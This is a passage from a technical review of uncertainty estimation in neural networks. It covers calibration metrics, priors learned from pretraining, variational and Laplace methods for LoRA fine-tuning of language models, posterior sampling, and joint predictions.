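Average ranks ignore the size of a difference. If method A beats method B by 0.1 points on two tasks but loses by 20 points on a third, A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67), though B is clearly the safer choice. Misleading ranks are a real risk when most methods score close together, as they did in Mucsányi and colleagues' test of spotting wrong answers.

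ECE can favor a less accurate model. On shifted RxRx1 images, one variational method in Seligmann and colleagues' comparison had 0.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.009, while the deep ensemble had 12.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.071. The ensemble had the better NLL, at 5.677. The variational method's NLL was 7.213, worse than the 7.038 that would come from giving all 1,139 treatments equal probability. The trade-off is milder in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), where a Laplace approximation had slightly lower average ECE than the proposed method but was clearly less accurate.

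NLL and the Brier score can also mislead, as an example from Galil and colleagues shows. One model predicts the stock market with 95% accuracy and always has a confidence of 0.95. Another is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The first model has the better ECE, NLL and Brier score. Yet an investor who acts only on the second model's predictions with 0.6 confidence will never lose money, while the first model's wrong predictions can't be identified because its confidence is always the same.

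Tuning can also decide a comparison. Mucsányi and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis method on the same type and strength of corruption they used to test detection, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruption one level stronger. Kirchhof and colleagues gave every method ten rounds of tuning, but note that this may be too few for methods with many settings. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and those settings may not suit newer models.

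As with CLIP and sketches, the pretraining data may also contain material similar to the test set. Kirchhof and colleagues require the pretraining and test data to be separate, which is easy to check for a model pretrained on ImageNet but hard for one trained on much of the web. One solution is to generate new questions, as Samplawski and colleagues do by plotting random mathematical functions and asking which formula matches each plot.

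Many suites also leave out the most relevant competitors. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) excludes deep ensembles because they need too much computation. Seligmann and colleagues included ensembles but did not compare them with a larger pretrained network. Landgraf and colleagues came closer to making that comparison. Replacing the smallest SAM2 encoder with the large one raised overlap on clear street scenes from 76.6% to 82.4%, while the best uncertainty method raised it only to 76.8%. They say larger encoders showed the same trends, but their detailed uncertainty results cover only the smallest.

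## Can pretraining supply the prior for Bayesian transfer learning?

The prior in a Bayesian neural network is almost always a bell curve centred on zero, with the same width for every weight. It makes small weights more probable than large ones but contains no information about which weights are useful for recognizing fur or wheels. A pretrained network does contain such information, and under Bayes' rule the posterior from pretraining could become the prior for the new task.

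Ordinary transfer learning passes on a single setting of the weights as the starting point for fine-tuning. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) argue that a good optimizer should reach the same solution wherever it starts, unless several solutions fit equally well. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, pretraining set the weight v on the night-time feature to 1, and daytime photographs give no reason to change it. But weight decay, which amounts to a prior centred on zero, shrinks v at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, 6,000 plain gradient steps take v from 1 to about 0.002. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, v is still 0.999 after the same number of steps. A prior centred on the pretrained value would keep v at 1 in both cases.

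### From training snapshots to a prior

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues build the prior with SWAG, one of the methods in Seligmann and colleagues' comparison. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, designed it to continue training a finished network at a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights wander around a low-loss region instead of settling. The normal distribution that SWAG fits to the snapshots is

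w ~ N(w̄, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

The mean w̄ is the average of the snapshots. Σ_diag contains each weight's variance. Σ_low-rank = DDᵀ/(K − 1) shows which weights move together. The K columns of D are the last K snapshots' deviations from the running average.

A full covariance matrix for a network with 23 million weights would have over 500 trillion entries. SWAG stores only K + 2 numbers per weight, or seven with the usual K of 5. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reduces storage further by applying SWAG to a fine-tuning method that trains only r² numbers per adapted matrix. With r = 16 and K = 5, SWAG then stores 1,792 numbers per matrix.

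Suppose three snapshots of two weights are (0.9, 2.1), (1.0, 2.0) and (1.1, 1.9). Their average is (1, 2). Both weights vary, but their sum is always 3. If we measure deviations from the final average to simplify the arithmetic, each weight has a variance of 0.0083, and their covariance is −0.005. The variance is 0.0033 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0.0133 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The prior therefore penalizes the first kind of change more than the second.

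### How strongly the prior pulls

This distribution is too narrow to use directly, because certainty about the best weights for one task doesn't justify certainty about another. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore multiply the covariance by a factor λ of at least 1. Fine-tuning then minimizes

loss on the new data + ½(w − w̄)ᵀ(λΣ)⁻¹(w − w̄)

where Σ is the SWAG covariance. Suppose the new data alone would move the weights by a distance of 1 in some direction, and their loss rises by half the squared distance from that point. If the prior variance in that direction is s, the best compromise moves the weights by λs/(λs + 1). In the two-weight example, this gives:

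| λ | Movement when both weights rise | Movement when one rises and one falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The weights barely leave their pretrained values at λ = 1, but at λ = 10,000 the prior hardly matters and pretraining contributes little beyond the initial weights. Using 100 times as many labels makes the data loss 100 times as steep, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100. So a learned prior should help most when labels are scarce.

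Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose λ on held-out data and found that setting it too low did much more harm than setting it too high. Holding out data is awkward when labels are scarce. *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes choosing such settings by maximizing a lower bound on the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior.

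The last step is to add a new output layer, with an ordinary zero-centred prior, and fine-tune. This can mean optimizing for the single most probable set of weights, which takes the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning, or sampling from the posterior with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses small batches of data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues averaged ten sampled networks from five runs, so each prediction took ten times the compute. In the published version, they estimate that fitting the prior takes about a quarter of one pass through ImageNet, and that tuning λ adds a seventh to the fine-tuning time.

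### The prior's gain and the averaging gain

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 that SimCLR had pretrained on ImageNet. SimCLR needs no labels, because it trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same image. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 by number of labelled training images:

| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
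| Ordinary transfer, one network | 61.0% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary transfer, ensemble of ten | 57.0% | 32.3% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Learned prior, one network | 49.3% | 26.8% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Learned prior, Bayesian average | 43.1% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Zero-centred prior, Bayesian average | 68.0% | 44.9% | 11.6% | 4.4% |

With 1,000 labels, the learned prior lowered the error by 10.0 points, and Bayesian averaging lowered it by another 5.2. Ensembling the ordinary networks lowered their error by 4.5 points, nearly as much as Bayesian averaging, so most of the Bayesian method's lead over the ensemble came from the prior. The comparison doesn't include an ensemble of networks trained with the learned prior, which would have been a fairer competitor.

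The benefit of averaging also depended on the task. With 100 labels, the learned prior cut the error on flower photographs from 66.0% to 49.9%, and averaging lowered it only slightly more, to 48.9%. On pet photographs, the prior cut the error from 55.7% to 51.2%, and averaging lowered it to 47.3%.

Priors from pretraining with labels also helped, though less. The Bayesian average's error on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels was 24.9%, against 21.6% with SimCLR. For labelling every pixel of an image, the gains over ordinary transfer were about one point. (The main results show a gain of more than three points on street scenes, but the baseline there appears to be a copying error, since an appendix gives a higher figure for the same method.)

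Bayesian averaging with a learned prior had the best NLL and the best calibration on CIFAR-10. With a zero-centred prior, Bayesian averaging was less accurate than ordinary transfer learning but still had a better NLL, so the ordinary networks' confidence must have been badly wrong.

Shift was tested on CIFAR-10.1. With 1,000 labels, the error was 52.0% for ordinary transfer, 48.0% for one network with the learned prior and 43.0% for the Bayesian average. The Bayesian average improved on ordinary transfer by 9.0 points under shift, compared with 15.2 points on unshifted test images.

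This is an improvement, but it doesn't look like effective robustness. With 1,000 labels, ordinary transfer had an error of 36.8% on the original test set and 52.0% on CIFAR-10.1. With 10,000 labels, the errors were 10.9% and 21.3%. On a straight line between these results, a model with the Bayesian average's 21.6% error on the original test set would have an error of about 34% on CIFAR-10.1, but the Bayesian average's was 43.0%. Two points make only a rough trend line, but there is no sign in them that the learned prior helped specifically with the shift. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the good calibration lasted.

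### A better-tuned baseline

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, set out to test the method on medical images and found that ordinary transfer worked much better than Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had reported. With the same pretrained weights and 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, they got an error of 19.1%, compared with the 36.8% reported earlier. Their single ordinary network also had a lower error than the published Bayesian average of ten. Another research group had independently reached about 20% with a similar network.

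Harvey and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset and number of labels. They compared ordinary transfer with two learned priors, both centred on the pretrained weights. The isotropic prior gives every weight the same variance, so it is just weight decay toward the pretrained weights instead of toward zero. The low-rank prior uses the SWAG covariance. All the results are for single networks, averaged over three training samples:

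| Task and number of labels | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, isotropic | Accuracy, low-rank | NLL, ordinary | NLL, isotropic | NLL, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 80.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Flowers, 510 | 78.9% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Pets, 370 | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| Aircraft, 1,000 | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 2.46 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
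| Aircraft, 5,000 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.2% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 labeled images of skin lesions, the AUROC was 85.6% for ordinary transfer, 86.5% for the isotropic prior and 86.6% for the low-rank one. The only large gain was on aircraft, and it disappeared with more labeled images. With one labeled image per class, the learned priors often did worse than ordinary transfer, but tuning was unreliable because holding out an image for validation left its class with no training example.

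Harvey and colleagues suspect that careful tuning explains most of the difference from the earlier results, though they could not isolate the cause. Tuning could have this effect because a low learning rate or little weight decay leaves weights like the night-time one near their pretrained values, so a well-tuned ordinary network already behaves somewhat as if it had a learned prior.

They also found two faults in the original code. It multiplied the low-rank part of the covariance by λ² instead of λ, and it kept ordinary weight decay, which pulled the weights toward zero while the learned prior pulled them toward their pretrained values. An undocumented setting also added 0.1 to every weight's prior variance, and Harvey and colleagues kept it. In the two-weight example at λ = 1, this changes the variances from 0.0033 and 0.0133 to 0.103 and 0.113, which removes most of the learned difference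 between them. The effect is smaller when λ is large, but this setting may be one reason the isotropic prior did about as well.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had attributed their gains to the learned prior bringing the lowest point of the training loss closer to that of the test loss. Harvey and colleagues measured this distance for three samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The learned prior came closer in one sample, ordinary transfer came closer in another, and the two were about even in the third.

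Pulling weights toward their pretrained values is worth trying when labels are scarce, because it needs almost no extra compute and sometimes helps a lot. The case for the learned covariance is weaker, since it adds roughly two points of accuracy on some tasks. Whether Bayesian averaging helps is unsettled, because Harvey and colleagues tested only single networks. They expect ensembling to improve their tuned baseline too, so a fair test would compare the Bayesian average with an ensemble of tuned baselines. They did not test any of the methods under dataset shift.

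In principle, a learned prior could prevent the failure of Bayesian averaging on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues point out that SWAG probably gives very little variance to weights that the data don't determine, such as those on corner pixels that are always black. Using such a distribution as the prior would keep those weights from taking random values. But a large λ increases their prior variance too, and the added 0.1 alone is ten times the prior variance that caused the failure on MNIST.

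### Priors for unfamiliar inputs

Pretrained weights can be a good centre for a prior and still give confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) argue in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that the usual prior over weights only weakly constrains a network's predictions away from its training data. They instead add noise to the training inputs and train the network to be uncertain about the noisy inputs. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) generalizes the idea with context points, inputs chosen to specify where the prior should make predictions uncertain.

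Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to pretrained models in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. Their prior gives more probability to weights that make uncertain predictions on inputs meaningfully different from the fine-tuning data. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes how to build such a prior by setting a target output for each context point and using the pretrained model's features to determine how the outputs for different points should vary together.

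In a simplified version, the target is equal logits for every label. Suppose a classifier for three dog breeds has a photograph of a truck as a context point. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 would give beagle a probability of 0.96, and logits of 1, 0 and 0 would give it 0.58. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared logits, it is 16 times as large for the first prediction as for the second. Fine-tuning then has to fit the dog photographs while keeping the predicted probabilities for the truck close to equal.

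Rudner and colleagues found that their prior significantly improved calibration, selective prediction and detection of unfamiliar classes for both images and text. But context points give the model information about unfamiliar inputs that an ordinary ensemble doesn't get. Roschewitz and colleagues used the same kind of information in a much simpler way, by adding texture photographs to the data for temperature scaling, so their method would be a natural baseline. The choice of context points also matters, because training a model to be uncertain about trucks may not make it uncertain about coyotes.

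Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, build a prior without outside data. It depends on both the training inputs and the new input, and it becomes less certain as the new input gets farther from the training data. To learn how predictions degrade, they draw many small samples from the training set, which differ by chance and so imitate mild shifts. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift than existing methods. But resampling can't create a kind of input that the training set lacks, so this method may be less suited to entirely new conditions.

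*Be Confident in What You Know* (2024) finds that large vision models adapted with only a few examples can be underconfident, and it strengthens the prior belief from pretraining to make them more confident. *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* (2025) centres its prior on the pretrained model's logits so that fine-tuning doesn't move predictions too far from what the model had learned. This helps if the pretrained model predicts well on the new inputs, but it also preserves any confident mistakes the model makes on them.

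## Can Bayesian training reach billions of parameters, and what does it add?

The network used to test learned priors had about 23 million weights, and many language models have billions. A Gaussian posterior over N weights needs N means and an N × N covariance matrix. For a billion weights, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up 4 million terabytes at four bytes per entry, while the weights take up 4 gigabytes.

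Every practical method therefore discards most of the matrix. Some keep only one variance per weight. Others treat a small part of the network as uncertain, such as its last layer or LoRA matrices, and leave the rest fixed.

### Learning a spread for every weight

Variational learning trains a distribution q over the weights instead of a single setting. It minimizes

λ × (average loss over weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ p)

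Here p is the prior and λ is usually the number of training examples. The KL term measures how far q is from the prior, and it stops q from shrinking to a single point.

The balance between the two terms sets the spread of each weight. If the loss has curvature h along one weight, giving that weight a variance of σ² raises the average loss by ½hσ². The best compromise is

σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

where δ comes from the prior and acts as weight decay. With 10,000 training examples and a negligible δ, a weight with a curvature of 1 gets a standard deviation of 0.01, and one with a curvature of 0.01 gets 0.1. The less the data constrain a weight, the more it varies.

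The difficulty has been to optimize this objective in large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, do it with an optimizer called IVON (improved variational online Newton). At each step, IVON:

1. draws weights θ at random around the current mean m;
2. calculates the gradient g of the loss at θ;
3. estimates the curvature as g × (θ − m)/σ² and adds it to a running average, h;
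4. moves the mean against the averaged gradient, taking smaller steps where h is large;
5. recalculates σ from h.

The third step works because the gradient changes faster where the loss is more curved. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.3 at the mean, a curvature of 4 and a σ of 0.1. One σ above the mean, the gradient is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 0.1/0.01 = 7. One σ below, the gradient is −0.1 and the estimate is −0.1 × −0.1/0.01 = 1. Each estimate is off by 3, but their average is the true curvature of 4, which is why IVON averages over many steps.

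Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, stores two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON stores the curvature instead of the squared gradient and computes each weight's spread from it, so it needs no extra pass through the network. An earlier variational optimizer had to square each training example's gradient separately, which nearly doubled the training time of a small image network.

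### IVON from GPT-2 to image networks

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared IVON with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better:

| Parameters | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
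| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, this lowers the NLL by about 0.03 per token. The gain is small, but it did not shrink as the models grew, and averaging predictions over more than eight sampled models improved perplexity further. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for good IVON settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's settings from earlier work. IVON took 23% longer than AdamW to train the smallest model and 19% longer to train the middle one. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the random sampling and to code they had not fully optimized.

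The image results separate the benefit of better training from the benefit of averaging. In this table, "mean only" is one network that uses IVON's mean weights, and the baseline is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which did better than AdamW on images:

| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | IVON, mean only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
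| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | IVON, 64 samples | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ensemble of five, SGD | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Ensemble of five, IVON | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

On ImageNet, IVON's mean weights alone gave most of the improvement in accuracy and NLL, while averaging predictions over sampled weights helped calibration more. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ordinary networks beat 64 samples from one IVON run on accuracy and NLL, and an ensemble of IVON runs beat both. IVON therefore improves the members of an ensemble but doesn't replace the ensemble.

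The tests on unfamiliar and corrupted images used only the small CIFAR-10 network. IVON raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 86.7% to 89.2% and for detecting flowers from 86.3% to 89.0%. SWAG did about equally well on both. IVON did best on mildly corrupted images, but SWAG was clearly better on heavily corrupted ones.

An earlier version of IVON also won a 2021 competition to match the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The win shows that it approximates the posterior well, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had done worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images.

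### IVON for fine-tuning

To apply IVON to a model with billions of parameters, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, restrict it to the LoRA matrices. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. IVON's extra work took less than 1% of each training step. These are averages over the six sets:

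| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1% | 0.218 | 2.24 |
| Averaged weights | 77.2% | 0.131 | 0.73 |
| SWAG | 77.2% | 0.081 | 0.60 |
| Laplace approximation | 75.7% | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| IVON, mean only | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| IVON, ten samples | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |

IVON's gain in accuracy came from the mean weights. Averaging ten samples improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Multiplying the variances by a number between 0 and 1 after training adjusts this trade-off, with 0 giving the mean-only network. Cong and colleagues suspect that IVON helps by preventing overfitting on small datasets, since the variational objective favours flat regions of the loss.

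The "averaged weights" row is for a single network whose weights are the average of several training snapshots. This network achieved 92% of SWAG's reduction in NLL without averaging any predictions, so most of SWAG's improvement over AdamW didn't require a distribution over weights at prediction time. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, ensembles, or a test under shift.

### A Gaussian around finished weights

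The Laplace approximation leaves training unchanged. It takes the finished weights as the mean of a Gaussian and uses the curvature of the loss at that point to set the covariance:

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F measures curvature summed over the training data, and λ here is the precision of the prior, or one divided by its variance. If a weight has a curvature of 99 and the prior precision is 1, the weight's variance is 1/100.

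To make a prediction, the method usually treats the logits as linear functions of the weights near the solution. If J is the gradient of a logit with respect to the weights, the variance of that logit is JᵀΣJ. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a logit of 2, a probability of 0.88. If J is 5 for the weight above, the logit's variance is 25/100 = 0.25, and averaging over it gives a probability of 0.87. If another question has the same logit but a J of 20, the variance is 4 and the probability falls to 0.78. Temperature scaling would give both questions the same probability because their logits are equal.

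The full matrix F is too large even for LoRA. Llama-2 with a LoRA rank of 8 has about 6 million trainable weights, so F would have about 36 trillion entries. A last-layer Laplace approximation avoids this by treating only the output layer's weights as uncertain.

A Kronecker-factored approximation covers every layer but ignores covariances between layers. Within a layer, it replaces the curvature matrix with the product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 280 trillion to 34 million. LoRA's matrices are thin, so one of the two factors is tiny, but the other is as large as the pretrained weight matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which stores a low-rank version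 of the large factor and adds 1 to 5% to the memory used in fine-tuning.

### Laplace-LoRA under shift

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on elementary science questions and tested it on similar questions and on questions from other subjects, including health. In one version of the experiment, they trained on all the data for a fixed number of steps. In the other, they held out a fifth of the data and used it first to pick the best checkpoint and then to set the temperature or the Laplace prior.

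| Training | Method | Accuracy, science | ECE, science | NLL, science | Accuracy, health | ECE, health | NLL, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Plain LoRA | 78.7% | 0.161 | 0.99 | 48.3% | 0.342 | 2.09 |
| Fixed length | Ensemble of three | 79.3% | 0.133 | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.310 | 1.95 |
| Fixed length | Laplace, all LoRA layers | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.65 | 49.1% | 0.179 | 1.50 |
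| Held-out data | Plain LoRA | 77.7% | 0.098 | 0.71 | 47.7% | 0.232 | 1.48 |
| Held-out data | Temperature scaling | 77.7% | 0.072 | 0.67 | 47.7% | 0.174 | 1.36 |
| Held-out data | Average of recent checkpoints | 78.2% | 0.047 | 0.65 | 48.1% | 0.175 | 1.34 |
| Held-out data | Laplace, last layer | 77.6% | 0.054 | 0.66 | 46.6% | 0.153 | 1.31 |
| Held-out data | Laplace, all LoRA layers | 78.1% | 0.035 | 0.62 | 46.6% | 0.176 | 1.35 |

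(The paper's results under shift list another dataset's figures for the ensemble on science questions. The figures here come from its main results.)

With a fixed length of training, Laplace-LoRA was far better calibrated than plain LoRA or an ensemble. But the second training setup lowered plain LoRA's NLL on health questions to 1.48, about the same as Laplace-LoRA had reached in the first. In the second setup, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA were nearly tied on health questions, and averaging the predictions of up to three recent checkpoints did about as well with no extra training. That setup did not include an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models.

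Laplace-LoRA kept a clearer lead on questions closer to the training data. On harder school science questions from another source, its NLL was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for temperature scaling and 0.95 for plain LoRA. Its prior can also be set from the training data alone, by maximizing an estimate of the evidence. Temperature scaling needs held-out labels, so Laplace-LoRA has an advantage when labels are too scarce to hold any out.

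### Bayesian adapters since Laplace-LoRA

Later methods differ mainly in which LoRA numbers they treat as random. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning and keeps B fixed at prediction time:

W = W₀ + B(A_mean + A_spread ∘ noise)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and a rank of 8, A has 32,768 variances. All the random variation passes through B, so the layer's weights can vary only in the few directions set by B. ScalaBL, a 2025 method, puts a random vector between B and A whose length equals the rank, so at rank 8 it learns only eight variances per layer.

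*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds the noise after fine-tuning. The method, TFB, rewrites B in terms of its singular values, which show how strongly B amplifies each direction. It then divides the noise in each direction by the singular value, so that noise in every direction affects the layer's weights equally. One number sets the overall noise level for the whole model. Samplawski and colleagues tested a version that searches for the largest noise level that keeps the NLL on the training data within 0.3% of its original value.

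Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods in 2026 on Qwen3, a family of language models. The table shows their smallest and largest models on ordinary test questions from a school science benchmark, with 1,119 training examples:

| Method | Accuracy, 0.6 billion | ECE, 0.6 billion | NLL, 0.6 billion | Accuracy, 14 billion | ECE, 14 billion | NLL, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.1% | 0.363 | 3.96 | 93.5% | 0.057 | 0.54 |
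| Temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.084 | 1.06 | 93.5% | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| LoRA ensemble of ten | 62.3% | 0.245 | 2.53 | 93.5% | 0.049 | 0.33 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 58.3% | 0.057 | 1.03 | 90.1% | 0.457 | 0.85 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.90 | 93.6% | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 0.122 | 1.02 | 93.6% | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 0.224 | 2.03 | 93.5% | 0.045 | 0.37 |

BLoB beat temperature scaling on the smallest model, partly because it was more accurate. Its NLL was only about 0.02 lower on the next three models, and temperature scaling was better on the largest. Laplace-LoRA became badly underconfident on the larger models, with an average confidence of about 45% at 14 billion parameters. It also needed far more memory at prediction time than the other methods, and its memory use grew quickly with model size.

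Temperature scaling had an unusual advantage in some of these tests because it used a large set of labeled examples, most of which would normally be used for training. On commonsense questions, Samplawski and colleagues set the temperature with 30,164 held-out examples, even when the model had only 160 to train on.

In one test under shift, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about medical scans with added noise. Every method lost accuracy as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, plain LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. In another test, models trained on logic problems written as formulas had to solve the same kind of problem drawn as circuits. No method generalized well from formulas to circuits, though all of them did from circuits to formulas.

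BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB need a full pass through the model for every sample, so averaging ten samples takes roughly ten times the compute of plain LoRA or temperature scaling.

### The case for sampling

All these methods assume that the posterior has a simple shape. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that researchers should stop refining such approximations and sample from the posterior instead. Sampling once took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. According to Sommer and Rügamer, recent samplers take about as long as the initial training if each run starts from a trained network. They recommend many parallel runs, which amounts to training a deep ensemble and then sampling around each member.

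In recent studies, sampling had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble for an image network with 11 million parameters (0.26 compared with 0.30) and for a vision transformer with 22 million (0.77 compared with 0.99, with the same accuracy). The largest experiment sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in Llama 3. Compared with ordinary training, sampling raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but it also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. The baseline was one network, so the result doesn't show that sampling beats an ensemble.

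More faithful sampling also wouldn't fix the failure of Bayesian averaging on corrupted images, which Izmailov and colleagues traced to the posterior under a standard prior. Sommer and Rügamer defend that kind of prior, but the image results they cite are for ordinary test data and don't show how it performs on corrupted images.

The main practical obstacle is the computation needed for prediction. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as an ordinary one, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. They propose storing all the samples and compressing them into a smaller set. For the largest language models, they suggest sampling only the LoRA matrices.

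They also concede that the benefits for open-ended text generation are still unclear. Many different sentences can be good answers to one request, so a model that has learned exactly which answers are plausible can still produce varied text. The case for Bayesian training is stronger when a language model has to choose from fixed options, as in sorting patients by urgency, because a wrong answer there can reflect gaps in what the model has learned.

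### Better knowledge or softer probabilities?

A Bayesian method can improve NLL by finding better weights, by making all predictions less confident, or by lowering confidence specifically on inputs where the training data provide little evidence. Only the third reflects epistemic uncertainty in the useful sense.

IVON's accuracy gains are mostly of the first kind, since they appear with the mean weights alone. Much of the calibration improvement looks like the second kind. Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes language models extremely overconfident, so almost anything that softens their probabilities helps. Temperature scaling, which only softens probabilities, came within 0.01 of Laplace-LoRA's NLL on health questions and beat every Bayesian adapter in the table for the 14-billion-parameter model.

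On the health questions, where the shift was large, the methods' probabilities scored worse than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have. Suppose a model is right 47% of the time, always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.47 and splits the rest equally among the other three. Its NLL would be about 1.27, better than Laplace-LoRA's 1.35 or the last-layer version's 1.31. Nobody would know the 47% in advance, but this model's confidence does nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the original science questions, the same calculation gives about 0.77, well above Laplace-LoRA's 0.62. Laplace-LoRA's confidence was therefore informative on familiar questions, but under the larger shift any such information was not enough to make up for its remaining overconfidence.

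Llama 3's higher AUROC is better evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because softening every prediction by the same rule would not necessarily separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Questions with two possible answers allow a sharper test, because temperature scaling never changes how a model's answers to them rank by confidence. If a Bayesian adapter with the same accuracy ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, softer probabilities could not explain the gain.

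## What do joint predictions show that a single probability hides?

Suppose a gambler has two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, which the gambler thinks are equally likely. For the gambler, each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. But the probability of ten heads in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. Scoring each toss separately can't distinguish these two states of knowledge. Accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score all have this limitation as researchers normally use them.

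The difference matters if the gambler wins a dollar for each head and can choose a coin before each of ten tosses. A gambler who tosses only the fair coin wins $5 on average. A better plan is to toss the trick coin first. If it lands heads, the gambler keeps tossing it and wins $10 in total. If it lands tails, the gambler switches to the fair coin and wins $4.50 on average. The plan therefore wins $7.25 on average. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use a similar pair of coins in *The Neural Testbed* to argue that good decisions need joint predictions, which give a probability to each combination of outcomes.

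Joint predictions can matter even when there is no chance to learn. In an example from Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, a service recommends two of four films and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. There are two equally common types of viewer, and the service doesn't know which type it has. These are the probabilities that the viewer enjoys each film:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
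|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of viewer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Second type of viewer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Type unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest individual probabilities, but a viewer of either type has about a 14% chance (0.27 × 0.50) of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 have lower individual probabilities, yet every viewer is almost certain to enjoy one of them.

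### Networks with a random index

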